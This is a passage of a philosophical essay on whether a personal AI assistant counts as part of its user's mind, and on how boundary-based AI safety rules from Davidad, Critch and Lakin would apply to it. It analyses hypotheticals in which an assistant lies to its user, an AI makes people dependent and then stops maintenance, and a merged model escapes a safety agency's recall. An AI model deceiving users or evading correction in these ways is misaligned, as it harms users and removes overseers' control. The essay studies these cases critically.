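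They say that a user who hands some control to an intelligent tool "pulls in" their own blanket, because the user no longer controls certain actions or attends to certain signals. Before September, Noreen checked her bank statement for missing payments and wrote the reminders herself. Now her assistant does both, so by this description her boundary has shrunk. A supporter of the extended mind thesis could say that it has grown, since the assistant now does the checking as part of her.

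Murray-Smith and colleagues hope to detect such shifts from data, which would let designers see how a product changes the boundary between people and machines. Their paper is theoretical and presents no working system or results. The method could plausibly show that Noreen has stopped looking at her bank statements. But this is true under both the shrinking and growing descriptions, so showing it would not help us choose between them.

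### Scoring user, assistant and pair

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, look for individuals without starting from a boundary such as skin. Ideally, they write, visitors to another planet could use such a method while knowing very little about the life there. They propose that an individual is a collection of things that carries information from its past into its future. In the simplest form, its score is the mutual information between its state now and its state one step later:

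I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁)

Krakauer and colleagues had cases such as microbes, ant colonies and viruses in mind, so applying their approach to Noreen is an inference. Suppose she and her assistant are working on two translations. She revises one while the assistant checks the terminology in the other, and they swap every evening. Each text is equally likely to need British or American spelling, independently of the other. The variable for each of them is the spelling that their current text requires.

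| What is scored | One-day step | Two-day step | One-day step, with a remembered fact added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noreen | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Assistant | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The pair | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |

With a one-day step, Noreen's text today doesn't help predict her text tomorrow, because tomorrow she will have the other one. She and the assistant each score zero, while the pair preserves all the information, so only the pair looks like an individual. With a two-day step, each gets the same text back, and the pair's 2 bits are just the sum of its members' scores. The last column adds a yes-or-no fact that Noreen never forgets, such as whether she refuses to work for a certain publisher. This raises her score to 1 bit without changing how she and the assistant work together.

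Krakauer and colleagues expect this kind of dependence, and compare a choice of measurements to a filter that may reveal a pattern other filters hide. They also allow individuality to come in degrees and individuals to contain other individuals, so Noreen and the pair could both count as individuals. That is reasonable in biology, where an ant and its colony can both be units, but it means a high score for the pair doesn't make the assistant part of Noreen. Two human translators who swapped texts every evening would get the same scores without either becoming part of the other.

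Bourrat (2024), in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*, objects that these measures record association, not causation. For example, the length of a flagpole's shadow at noon today predicts its length at noon tomorrow but doesn't cause it. Bourrat proposes a causal version of the measure. Zhao also adds a causal test, in a theory designed for people and their AI systems.

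### Zhao's three criteria

Zhao's three requirements for becoming part of a user's thinking are mutual adaptation, functional equivalence and causal coupling, and each has a formal version.

For mutual adaptation, the assistant has to learn how this particular user decides things, beyond what it could predict about people in general. The user has to adapt to this particular assistant, so that losing it harms her performance more than switching between equivalent tools would. The two kinds of adaptation must depend on each other over at least six months. Zhao expresses the criterion as a threshold:

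I(Hₜ; Aₜ) > τ

H is the state of the human and A is the state of the assistant. To set τ, researchers would measure the mutual information between human collaborators doing the same task.

Functional equivalence has three parts. Blind judges can't tell the assistant's output from the user's, the assistant copes with new cases about as consistently as she does, and its internal organisation matches hers. If Noreen finds two jobs equally attractive, for example, the assistant should represent them as similar. For each function c in question, such as planning or choosing, Zhao writes φ for how well the person or the system performs it:

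φ(c, Aₜ) ≥ (1 − δ) × φ(c, H₀)

H₀ is the person's baseline, and δ is a tolerance based on how much people differ. Zhao gives the example of people who predict their own next-day schedules with 75% accuracy and vary by 8%. The assistant then needs an accuracy of 0.92 × 75%, or 69%.

The causal test asks what happens when someone deliberately changes the assistant:

P(Hₜ₊₁ | do(Aₜ := a′)) ≠ P(Hₜ₊₁)

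The expression do(Aₜ := a′) means that an experimenter sets the assistant's state to a′ rather than waiting for it to reach that state by itself. The result is positive if changing the 18 to 15 changes the rate Noreen quotes and the effect is specific to her. Zhao suggests testing this with random alterations. An experimenter would need Noreen's consent, since altering her record without it is a violation under the four-step argument.

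Zhao calculates an externalization ratio, E, to place a system on the five-level scale. The ratio compares the assistant's total performance across functions with the person's baseline, giving more weight to functions that matter more in that person's daily life.

| Level | What the system does | Zhao's examples | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Static | Stores information | Notebook, file system | Below 0.2 |
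| 1, Reactive | Learns from the user, but not the reverse | Autocomplete, spell-check | Below 0.2 |
| 2, Coupled | Adapts to the user, who adapts to it | Copilot, personal AI assistants | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| 3, Substitutive | Matches the user in some function | Predictive scheduling, writing in the user's style | 0.5 or more |
| 4, Integrated | Works coherently across many functions | A personal AI for most of life (conjectural) | 0.5 or more |

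On this scale, integration begins at Level 2. But systems achieve functional equivalence only at Level 3, and Zhao elsewhere requires all three criteria. An assistant like Noreen's, which Zhao would place at Level 2, therefore counts as part of its user's thinking by the scale but not by the criteria.

### Evidence that would refute the theory

Zhao lists five findings, any one of which would refute the theory:

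1. The accuracy with which AI systems predict their users stops improving for more than two years, despite at least ten times as much data.
2. Users don't measurably adapt to their systems.
3. People can always tell AI-generated content from human work, however long the system trains.
4. Changes in the system and changes in the user are uncorrelated.
5. A coupled system reproduces all the behaviour that a mental function produces, yet demonstrably lacks the function.

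This list is more specific than what most philosophical theories offer. No study has followed users long enough to test the three criteria together, so the theory remains a proposal. Zhao thinks two or three years of such research could confirm or refute all five findings.

The first four concern how accurate and closely coupled AI systems become. A critic of the extended mind thesis could expect success on all of them and still deny that the systems are parts of anyone's mind. The fifth is more relevant, but Zhao would look for it by checking whether a system that matches its user on familiar tasks fails on related ones that the user finds easy. A system that failed in this way would not handle new cases as the user does, so it would not meet the criterion of functional equivalence. It is hard to see what result could show that a system met all three criteria and still wasn't part of its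 user's mind.

Zhao considers this an advantage, because if a critic can't name an observable difference between a fully coupled system and a real part of the mind, the supposed difference is empty. But one observable difference is whether the system does its thinking for Noreen. It may do the same thinking as she does without doing it for her, as a rival translator with the same habits would.

Zhao's strongest objector points out that a very accurate weather model isn't part of the atmosphere. Zhao replies that the model sits outside the weather, while an assistant is in a continuous loop with its user. But a weather model would also be in a loop if officials seeded clouds whenever it predicted a drought. Its predictions would then affect the weather, and the model still wouldn't be part of the atmosphere.

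### The notebook again

Zhao disagrees with Clark and Chalmers about Otto's notebook because of the functional equivalence requirement. The notebook would probably pass the causal test, since a wrong address in it would mislead Otto and nobody else. But Zhao holds that something that memorises without generalising is only a record. The same requirement excludes a thermostat, which responds to a house and changes it but can't handle anything outside its narrow task.

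By that standard, though, Inga's memory of the address is also only a record, because it doesn't generalise to other museums. Her memory belongs to a brain that generalises, but Otto's notebook also belongs to a system that generalises, since that system includes his brain. The parity principle requires judging both by the same standard, which Zhao's theory doesn't seem to do.

The disagreement also affects which part of Noreen's assistant is the better candidate for being part of her mind. Clark and Chalmers' conditions favour the stored memory, which holds what she told the assistant. On its own, that memory is a file and belongs at Zhao's lowest level. Zhao's criteria favour the model working with the memory, because only the combination can plan or write as she would. A provider would therefore damage a different candidate by deleting her memory file than by replacing the model.

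### Strangers, colleagues and a swindler

Two strangers read the same newspaper every morning. If each misreads one headline in ten, and a headline is equally likely to report a strike or no strike, their beliefs about the strike share 0.32 bits, the same amount as the museum's deadline and Noreen's belief. A hundred such independent headlines would give 32 bits. A researcher could therefore get two people who have never met past a fixed threshold by counting more topics. Zhao anticipates this problem, noting that a person and an AI system may become similar because both move toward the same cultural average. The causal test excludes the strangers, as it did the burglar's photocopy. It would also help in Noreen's case, where the assistant may have a deadline stored only because it processed the same email she read.

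Close colleagues are harder to exclude. Two translators who have shared an office for ten years might be able to finish each other's work without an editor noticing. If one changes how she translates a legal term, the other might soon do the same, while translators elsewhere don't. Such a pair would meet the causal test and come close to functional equivalence in their work. They should also reach the threshold for mutual information, because Zhao sets it by measuring pairs like them.

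One could accept that two close colleagues are each part of the other's mind. Clark and Chalmers allow this for an unusually interdependent couple, but it seems far too generous a description of a good working relationship. Zhao could raise the threshold above anything human colleagues reach, but a stronger connection of the same kind isn't obviously a different relationship. Mutual information is also symmetrical (I(H; A) = I(A; H)), so it can't show whether the assistant is part of Noreen, she is part of the assistant, or both are parts of something else.

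The swindler is the most troubling case. Suppose he spends eight months as a retired teacher's financial adviser. He studies how the teacher makes decisions, learns to write the teacher's letters, and predicts the teacher's choices better than the teacher's family can. The teacher reorganises his affairs around the adviser and would be lost without him. If the swindler changes his plans on Monday, the teacher does something different on Tuesday. The swindler could meet all three of Zhao's criteria in this area of the teacher's life, even though he is the teacher's enemy and isn't part of his mind.

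Zhao distinguishes real integration from *deskilling*, in which the user loses an ability and the combined system also gets worse at new challenges. In real integration, the person and system together perform at least as well as the person did alone. This criterion would exclude a swindler who managed the teacher's finances badly. But a patient swindler might manage them better than the teacher ever did until he emptied the account, and before then, measurements of coupling and performance would not distinguish him from an honest adviser.

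The difference is that the swindler's work serves his own purposes, and he hides this from the person who might otherwise stop him. Zhao recommends that designers protect users' autonomy through regular checks of what users can do alone and openness about the system's influence. These recommendations are about building good systems and don't set conditions for being part of a mind. A condition about whose purposes the system serves would exclude the swindler, but no amount of mutual information could show that a system meets it.

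### What measurement can settle

An ideal study would follow a thousand willing users for two years. At random moments, researchers would change an entry in a user's stored memory, record what she did next, and then correct it. If Noreen quoted the altered rate 95 times out of 100, Clark could say that the entry is her memory, and a supporter of embedded cognition could say that she depends on it completely. Both views predict this result, so it would favor neither.

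The study could still correct mistakes about individual entries. If Noreen kept quoting 18 cents whatever the record contained, her brain would evidently be supplying the figure, and there would be only a weak case that the belief was located in the assistant. If altering an old note from September never changed anything she thought or did, the note would not be working as her memory, even if it contained a lot of information about her. The study might also find that her decisions depend heavily on the record and only slightly on the model.

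Such results would bear on the first premise of the argument about Otto, that the entries play the same role in explanations as beliefs in a brain. They could show that this is true of some of Noreen's entries and false of others. The argument also needs the premise that whatever plays this role belongs to the person's mind. The study couldn't test that premise, because people who accept it and people who reject it expect the same data.

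## How boundary-based safety rules change if the assistant counts as part of the user

Philosophers can leave open where Noreen's mind ends, but a rule requiring AI systems to respect people's boundaries has to refer to a specific boundary. The researchers who proposed such rules wrote mostly about skin, cell membranes and national borders, so any application of their definitions to Noreen's assistant is an inference.

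### A minimum for safety

David "Davidad" Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, hoped to make powerful AI safe without first teaching it everything people value. His *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions) is that a limited set of constraints that people can understand and AI systems can feasibly obey would make a catastrophe very unlikely. As *Safety First* (2024) explains, avoiding terrible outcomes may be a separate problem from getting everything we want, and perhaps an easier one.

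Davidad's favourite candidates for safety rules were constraints against violating boundaries. Lakin collects Davidad's statements of the plan in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), where MVP stands for "minimum viable product", the simplest version that works. In one statement, an AI "night watchman" guarantees everyone a baseline of security and does nothing else. It judges outcomes by how the worst-off citizen fares, counting both violations of that person's boundary and any lack of basic access to natural resources. Davidad thought boundary rules could stop people from dying of violence or pandemics, but probably not of cancer, because a tumour grows inside the boundary.

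In a 2024 dialogue with Lakin, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad said his ultimate goal was to formalise injunctions against harming people, against disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding them from cooperation. He agreed that boundaries wouldn't be enough and that clean water and air, for example, would need separate rules. Lakin proposes a similar minimum in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), where people whose membranes stay intact are safe and control what is inside, but have no guarantee that anything good will happen to them.

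Davidad has since changed his plan. He used to direct Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that AI had improved faster than he expected, so the programme dropped its plan to fund specialised AI systems and expanded its tools for mathematical proof. He left in 2026. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he says the original plan relied on worldwide coordination, which he no longer expects. He now hopes that many well-behaved AI systems will form a defensive coalition. This change affects who might enforce boundary rules but doesn't settle whether the rules make sense.

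### Inside, outside and the channels between

The mathematics comes from Critch. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), he divides the state of the world at each moment into four parts:

- V, the interior, which he calls the viscera
- A, the active boundary, made up of features that the interior mainly controls (roughly, actions)
- P, the passive boundary, made up of features that the environment mainly controls (roughly, perceptions)
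- E, the environment

These parts don't have to be separate regions of space. With the narrow boundary, V includes Noreen's beliefs, P is the screen she reads, and the whole assistant is in E. With the wide boundary, the assistant's stored memory and model move into V, and P includes whatever the assistant reads.

If a boundary were perfect, all influence between V and E would pass through A or P. Real boundaries leak. Critch measures the leaks with conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), which is how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z:

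Infiltration = Aggₜ I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfiltration = Aggₜ I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

Agg combines the scores for all the moments, for example by averaging them or taking the largest. Infiltration occurs if an observer who knows Noreen's current thoughts, actions and perceptions can better predict what she will think and do next by also learning about the rest of the world. This means information has reached her without passing through her perceptions. Exfiltration occurs if an observer who knows her actions and surroundings can better predict the outside world by also learning her thoughts. Information has then left her without passing through her actions, as it would if people could read minds.

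Critch's definition of a living system also requires the interior and the boundary to make decisions that keep the arrangement going. He represents this decision-making as a *decision rule*, which takes V, A and P at one moment and gives probabilities for V and A at the next. Since the rule doesn't use E, it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. This suggests that infiltration might matter morally because, if the environment reaches Noreen directly, what she does next is not entirely her own decision.

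### Crossings and violations

Critch doesn't object to every boundary crossing. A *crossing* is any passage through a boundary, while a *violation* is a crossing that overrides the agent's own way of deciding. He imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open up to exchange DNA. If Alex lets Bailey's decision rule keep operating, and Bailey decides to open up too, the DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it.

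Lakin drops this distinction in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) and defines a violation simply as infiltration. Davidad's example of a surgeon is a good reason to keep it. A patient may agree to let a surgeon cut out a tumour, but an AI guardian that protected only boundaries would stop the operation. Davidad therefore wanted "boundary protocols", an idea he credits to Critch, under which people could consent to having their boundaries crossed. But he didn't see how to work out the mathematics.

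### Measuring the intruder's edit

Suppose Noreen's stored memory contains one entry, which is either 18 or 15. Each night, an intruder tosses a fair coin to choose one of the two. With probability q, a security flaw lets him write his choice over the entry. In the morning, the screen shows the entry and Noreen believes it.

With the narrow boundary, the coin and the entry are both in E, and the screen is P. The screen alone determines Noreen's next belief, so someone who knows what is on it can't predict her belief any better by also learning about the coin or the entry. Infiltration is therefore 0 for every q.

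With the wide boundary, the entry is in V and only the coin is in E. Infiltration is now the amount by which knowing how the coin landed reduces uncertainty about tomorrow's entry for an observer who already knows today's.

Even when the intruder gets in, the entry changes only half the time, because the coin may pick the figure that was already there. So the entry changes with probability q/2. If the observer knows that the coin matches the current entry, no uncertainty remains. If it doesn't match, the entry changes with probability q. The two cases are equally likely, which gives:

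Infiltration = h(q/2) − h(q)/2

Here h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the *binary entropy*, the uncertainty about whether an event with probability p will happen. If the intruder always gets in (q = 1), infiltration is 1 bit, all the information the entry can hold. It is about 0.31 bits at q = 0.5 and about 0.052 bits at q = 0.1.

These figures are a better guide to how exposed Noreen is than to how much the attack harms her, because Critch defines infiltration over a range of possible histories. If the intruder were certain to come and write 15, the score would be 0 because there would be no uncertainty to reduce. If there were a 1% chance that he would come and change 18 to 15, the score would be about 0.08 bits, however much money Noreen lost. The result for a whole year also depends on Agg. If one night scores 1 bit and every other night scores 0, the result is 1 bit if Agg takes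 the largest score, but less than 0.003 bits if it takes the average.

The score also depends on what counts as a perception. Suppose the intruder steals Noreen's password and changes the figure on the page where she corrects entries herself. If that page is one of the wide boundary's ordinary inputs, the edit arrives through P and scores 0. The same edit made through a flaw in the database scores 1 bit. One could count the page as an input only when Noreen is using it, but that requires a rule about who may use it, which the formula doesn't include.

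Exfiltration also depends on the boundary. Suppose the provider copies the entry without asking, and nothing outside the assistant had revealed which figure it contained. Exfiltration is 1 bit with the wide boundary and 0 with the narrow one, because the narrow boundary places both the entry and the copy in E. Lakin associates exfiltration with a loss of privacy, and suggested to Davidad that other agents are sovereign from your point of view only insofar as you lack information about their internal state. By that standard, a provider with years of Noreen's records has already reduced her sovereignty, even if it never alters them.

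### Good edits, false pages and a lying assistant

Suppose that after the attack the provider's engineers restore the entry from a backup by writing directly into the store. An observer who sees only the current entry thinks the backup is equally likely to contain 18 or 15. The backup plays the same part in the calculation as the intruder's coin, so a successful repair scores 1 bit, just as a successful attack does. The formula has no term for whether the new figure is correct or whether Noreen wanted it.

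So a rule based on the wide boundary has to include consent. It could do this by comparing infiltration when Noreen agrees with infiltration when she refuses, though Critch doesn't propose this. If the engineers ask first, infiltration is 1 bit when she agrees and 0 when she refuses. For the intruder, it is 1 bit either way. The comparison distinguishes the engineers from the intruder, but it assumes that Noreen can give a meaningful answer. A blanket permission in the terms of service would be a poor substitute for asking her, much like the open invitation that Gertler's Elsa gave her demon.

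Consent doesn't help with false information that arrives by an ordinary route. Suppose a swindler's web page misstates what museums pay translators, and the assistant saves the figure. With the wide boundary, the page is part of P, so infiltration is 0. The assistant let the page in, just as it lets in true ones. A commenter on Lakin's essay about membranes raises the same problem for cells, which let in some viruses through the cells' own gates. Cells also let in nutrients, and the commenter can't explain the difference without referring to the cell's preferences, which boundaries were supposed to replace. Another commenter, on Lakin's explanation of Markov blankets, objects that it doesn't help much to know that attackers can reach you only through the inputs you know about.

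The score also misses deception by the assistant itself. If the assistant tells Noreen that a client has cancelled a job when the client hasn't, the lie starts and ends within the wide boundary, so it doesn't count as infiltration. The score is the same with the narrow boundary, because the lie then reaches her through the screen, which doesn't count as infiltration either.

| Event | Narrow boundary | Wide boundary |
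|---|---|---|
| Intruder overwrites the entry through a security flaw | 0 | 1 bit |
| Engineers restore the entry from a backup | 0 | 1 bit |
| Assistant saves a false figure from a web page | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant lies to Noreen | 0 | 0 |
| Provider secretly copies the entry (exfiltration) | 0 | 1 bit |

The narrow boundary gives 0 for the lie, but it places the assistant outside Noreen, where a further rule could govern what it may tell her. Davidad considers psychological harm a weak point of boundaries and calls for additional criteria, particularly against AI with superhuman powers of persuasion. One of his suggestions is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. If Noreen's assistant were such a system, this rule would stop it from communicating with her, which under the wide boundary would mean stopping one part of her from communicating with another.

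The wide boundary also makes a lying assistant resemble Davidad's example of cancer, because the harm is inside the boundary and a guardian that protects only the boundary would not intervene. If a technician tried to repair the assistant without Noreen's agreement, the guardian would have to stop the technician. Noreen could agree to the repair, but she has no reason to if she believes what the assistant tells her.

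### Nested boundaries and two alternatives

One remedy is for a safety rule to use two nested boundaries, an inner one around Noreen alone and an outer one around her and her assistant. Outsiders would have to respect both, while the assistant would have to respect the inner one. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein describe the mind as nested in this way in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, but a safety rule could have this structure even if they are wrong.

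With nested boundaries, the rules could treat the intruder's edit as a violation of the outer boundary and the assistant's lie as an abuse of a channel through the inner one. The rule about the channel would need a standard of honesty, since the lie still scores 0. But it would apply to the assistant, which the outer boundary alone treats as part of the person to be protected.

The outer boundary could also include the stored memory but not the model, since the memory is the better candidate for being part of Noreen's mind. However, ChatGPT's background process regularly rewrites its users' memory entries. With the model outside the boundary, each rewrite would bring in outside information and count as infiltration unless the route the model uses is part of P. Including the model would avoid this problem but create a worse one, because the same model would be inside every user's boundary,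 and replacing it with a better one would cross all those boundaries at once.

A commenter on Lakin's membranes essay expects any definition to have this kind of problem. In the commenter's view, a small membrane will leave easy ways to destroy someone without piercing it. If it is large enough to prevent that, people's membranes will overlap so much that the framework will depend on implied consent and the membranes will add nothing. Noreen's household shows how such an overlap could happen. If she and Daniel share a store, then when he corrects the time of her father's pill, he acts inside his own wide boundary but also intrudes into hers.

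An alternative is to protect the user's way of deciding, wherever it is located. This is close to Critch's idea of a violation. Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes Critch, who wants AI systems to respect a boundary around the independent decision-making of people who may want to correct them. A system could violate that boundary by tampering with a person's perceptions, actions or thoughts in a way that reduces her autonomy. Under this rule, the assistant's lie would count as a violation, since it is meant to keep Noreen from making up her own mind about the job. The rule would also allow the repair from the backup if she would have approved it.

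The drawback is that an AI system must then know how Noreen makes decisions and where her own decision-making ends. She lets the assistant choose her jobs for January. If its choices are part of how she decides, protecting how she decides means protecting the assistant, including its faults. If they aren't, the rule returns to the narrow boundary, which excludes the assistant. The rule also requires the kind of detailed model of a person that boundaries were meant to make unnecessary.

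The least ambitious remedy leaves the assistant outside Noreen's boundary and protects it as something she depends on. Davidad already planned separate provisions for clean water and food, and access to one's own records could be added. A supporter of embedded cognition could accept this remedy because it doesn't require deciding whether the record is part of her mind. But a provider that poisons a reservoir can bring in other water, while no substitute for Noreen's record would contain what the publisher did to make her refuse its work. A rule about dependencies would therefore have to protect this particular record, not just guarantee her a good assistant.

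If the intruder restores Noreen's rate before she wakes, such a rule could still allow punishment for the break-in, but she would not count as having lost the thing she depends on. Under the wide boundary, the intruder would have crossed it twice.

Critch's reason for favouring boundaries over preferences also supports the simpler remedies. He speculates that unrelated living systems would tend to develop similar norms for respecting boundaries, because they could all share the concepts of mutual information and causation. A wide boundary loses much of this advantage. An outsider can often see where a cell ends, but people who agree on every physical fact about Noreen's record can still disagree about whether it is part of her.

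A commenter on Davidad's dialogue with Lakin suggests that where people must choose the boundaries, as with property and towns, AI systems could avoid the dispute by following the boundaries that the law already protects. A legislature could likewise give stored memories special protection without deciding whether they are part of the user's mind. The nested rule seems to fit such a law best, provided the outer boundary encloses the memories but not the shared model, and the law states who may add to or change the memories.

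### Making people dependent and then leaving

A critic commenting on Lakin's compilation imagines an AI that automates the entire economy, waits until people have lost the ability to run it, and then stops all maintenance. People die because they can't support themselves. The critic argues that the AI has respected everyone's boundaries but still committed an evil betrayal.

Davidad's judgments about test cases, in a comment on Lakin's membranes essay, suggest that boundary rules would allow this. He writes that destroying someone's food sources almost certainly doesn't pierce their boundary, and that withholding a cure from a dying person definitely doesn't, because an omission has the same effect as doing nothing. The earlier stages would be allowed too, since giving people resources is probably no violation as long as they have the usual control over whether to accept them. These cases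 are why he wanted constructive goals, such as providing clean water, in addition to boundary rules.

Lakin's reply to the critic relies on promises. If Alice makes Bob a promise, she gives him a piece of herself and he plans around it, so breaking the promise steals something from him. Similarly, an AI that had agreed to support people would be stealing from them if it stopped. But the argument works only if there was an agreement. A company whose contract lets it close a service at a month's notice doesn't break a promise by giving that notice and closing it.

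Noreen's situation is a milder version of the critic's story. She gave up her paper diary by choice, and no one crossed any boundary to make her do it. If the provider now deletes her record, that counts as removing part of her under the wide boundary, which is much more serious than failing to help. *Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution* (2024) distinguishes stealing something from a house, which violates the boundary, from burning the house down, which destroys it. Changing the 18 is like the theft, and deleting everything is closer to the fire, though only for the outer boundary, since Noreen is still there. A commenter adds that constant theft can amount to destruction if the owner can never accumulate any property, and the same would be true if the provider rewrote her record every week.

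The provider could also leave the record intact and stop running the software that retrieves it. Nothing inside the wide boundary would change, but Noreen couldn't get at the record. In one of Davidad's test cases, someone encloses a person's house in concrete while she is inside. He thinks this probably does pierce her boundary. For him, piercing a boundary means making the simplified model that represents it less accurate, and a model of a typical person includes her ability to walk to nearby streets. If the model also included the ability to look up her own records, locking Noreen out would pierce her boundary for the same reason. Whether the model included that ability would depend on how common assistants had become.

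Widening people's boundaries doesn't address the automated economy, though. Farms and power stations aren't parts of anyone's mind under the trust-and-glue conditions, and counting them as parts would put each farm inside thousands of overlapping boundaries. Critch's concept of a *niche* is more suitable. Besides the organism's decision rule, he defines a *situation rule* for its surroundings, which predicts P and E without information from inside the organism. The organism's survival depends on both rules, and it has a niche if the situation rule keeps working and the environment stays hospitable enough. Withdrawing food or an assistant can ruin a niche without crossing a boundary. The definition identifies this loss but doesn't give anyone a duty to prevent it.

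Such a duty would have to cover the whole history, because each step may look harmless. Davidad's hypothesis allows this, since it concerns features of whole sequences of events in a model of the world. One possible constraint is that a provider must never leave its users unable to continue without it. For Noreen, this could mean a readable copy of her record, updated every night, that another company's software could use. For an automated economy, it would mean keeping enough people trained to run the power stations, which would be far more expensive and harder to justify each year that nothing went wrong.

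The Cognitive Revolution reports that Davidad now regards biological humans' gradual loss of power as inevitable, though not necessarily bad. Anyone who agrees that it is inevitable has even more reason to care what happens if the AI systems withdraw.

### Merging with AI as protection

In *Plausibility of cyborgism for protecting boundaries?*, Lakin also asks whether people could defend their boundaries from the inside. Parents can protect a child by keeping the child indoors all day, or by helping the child grow stronger. Lakin's suggestions for adults include AI assistants that filter out potentially manipulative information, others that help with contracts and negotiations, and *cyborgism*, the close combination of human and AI abilities.

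A filter of this kind guards Noreen's senses from outside under the narrow boundary and is part of them, somewhat like an eyelid, under the wide one. Either way, it can check what a web page claims as well as how it arrived, so it could help with the swindler's page, which a check for infiltration misses. It could compare the page's figures with what museums have paid her and leave the false one out of her record.

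But Noreen then never sees what the filter discards. If it wrongly discards a complaint from the museum, that doesn't count as an infiltration of either boundary, and she may not learn of the mistake until the museum stops sending her work. The filter also gives attackers a new target. A commenter on *Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution* describes membranes as filters that an agent configures, and warns that a manipulated agent may configure its membrane to let harmful things in. An attacker who can't get a false invoice past the filter might persuade Noreen to relax its settings, perhaps by convincing her that it has been blocking real clients.

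Merging would also protect the assistant from outside correction. If the model is part of Noreen, a rule against interfering with her also covers the model. A safety agency that discovered a dangerous fault in the model would need consent from her and every other user to withdraw it. Companies would then have a commercial reason to call their products extensions of their customers, as OpenAI's advertising already does. If nested boundaries left the shared model outside, the agency could withdraw it at once, as long as Noreen could still read her record.

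## Altering, reading or withdrawing a person's assistant

The intruder who changed 18 to 15 broke into an account and falsified a file. If the file was part of Noreen's mind, he may also have assaulted her. Carter and Palermos (2016) defend a similar conclusion about laptops and phones in *Is Having Your Computer Compromised a Personal Assault?*

### From broken laptops to assault

Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

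1. Intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for her mental or other faculties is personal assault.
2. Outside devices can partly constitute a person's mental faculties, provided she has properly integrated them into her thinking.
3. So intentionally compromising such a device plausibly counts as personal assault.

For the first premise, Carter and Palermos cite a British precedent that bodily injury may include injury to the parts of a victim's body "responsible for his mental and other faculties". They infer that the law protects a part because of what it does. But the precedent concerns parts of the body, so a judge could accept it fully and still exclude a laptop. Carter and Palermos anticipate this objection and answer that functionalism has gained ground in philosophy and that new devices are blurring the line between biological and digital life. Those may be reasons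 to change the law, but they don't show that it already covers devices.

The second premise uses Palermos's test of continuous mutual influence. Work on a laptop can pass this test, but a friend's number stored on a phone fails. Otto passes only if he keeps his notebook open all day and goes back and forth over its pages. Noreen asks for her rate about once a week, so her entry is more like the friend's number. By this standard, the intruder who changed the entry didn't assault her, though one who wrecked the assistant while she was spending an afternoon drafting with it might have.

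Carter and Palermos compare two people who install the same infected app. One has a new laptop, while the other has spent two years arranging folders, shortcuts and settings until he can work fluently. The malware wrecks both machines, but Carter and Palermos think only the second owner is a victim of assault. It is unclear, though, whether the hacker intended to harm a part of anyone, since he meant to wreck laptops and knew nothing about their owners. A prosecutor might call him reckless, because some people who downloaded the app were bound to be like the second owner, but the first premise requires intent.

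### Replacement, pain and property

One objection to treating a laptop as part of its owner is that she can buy another if it is wrecked. Carter and Palermos reply that bionic limbs may one day work as well as natural ones. If being replaceable made a body part mere property, cutting off someone's arm would then be only property damage. Their reply seems right about the kind of wrong involved, since cutting off a stranger's ponytail is assault even though hair grows back. But how easily the victim can replace what she lost does affect how serious the wrong is.

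A critic can add that software has backups. Carter and Palermos concede that, for now, this may remove the worry about hardware, because a new laptop can run exactly like the old one within a few hours. But the online account that holds the backup then matters more, and they conclude that companies such as Google and Apple may owe their users far more than anyone has recognised. They also expect future devices to adapt physically to their users, whose brains adapt in return, so that recovering from damage could take a long course of "technotherapy". Noreen's case doesn't depend on that prediction, because her record is already in an online account.

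A referee for Carter and Palermos's article suggested that harm to persons is special because persons feel pain, and damage to a laptop causes none. They reply that sexual crimes against unconscious victims are clear cases of assault, so pain isn't essential. This answers the point about pain, but it doesn't show that the laptop is part of its owner, whereas nobody disputes that an unconscious victim's body is part of her.

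Probably the most common objection, described on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), is that lost files are property, which their owner could have given away and which is distinct from who she is. Carter and Palermos respond with the case of Neil Harbisson, an artist born without colour vision, who wears a device anchored in his skull that turns colours into sounds. In 2012, police at a demonstration thought he was filming them and tried to pull it off. Suppose they had instead scrambled the way it turns colours into sounds, without touching his body. Carter and Palermos argue that calling this mere property damage would show a prejudice in favour of biology. Their argument is convincing for a device that works like a sense organ, but it is less clear that it applies to a record on a company's servers, which Noreen consults when she needs a figure.

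Ruiz Rivera (2026), in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, argues that Carter and Palermos's account counts too much as part of the mind and conflicts with the common assumption that some thinking happens wholly in the brain. Ruiz Rivera then raises a dilemma for anyone who accepts some version of the extended mind thesis. If "assault" just becomes the correct word for damaging certain devices, the word adds nothing to our view of how wrong the damage is. Otherwise, defenders of the thesis are assuming that the right against assault protects people more strongly than the right against property damage, which Ruiz Rivera considers a mistake. Most people, for example, would rather be shoved in a queue, which is assault, than have their house burned down, which is property damage.

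The dilemma is persuasive about how serious a wrong is, but the category can also affect who has to consent and what a victim can claim if she lost no money.

*Overcoming Deadlock* (2019) argues, against views like Ruiz Rivera's, that we have ethical as well as scientific reasons to prefer the extended mind thesis to embedded cognition. The ethical reasons might decide how we should treat Otto's notebook if the dispute is deadlocked, but they seem less able to show that the notebook is part of his mind.

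### Thoughts and stored data

In *Cyborg Rights* (2025), Palermos applies the extended mind thesis to privacy. According to Capriati's *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law* (2026), Palermos allows that Otto's notebook entries may not be beliefs, since beliefs change and connect with one another, but maintains that the notebook is still part of Otto's process of remembering. Palermos uses the term *mental data* for changing, interconnected information in devices that are integrated with their users' thinking.

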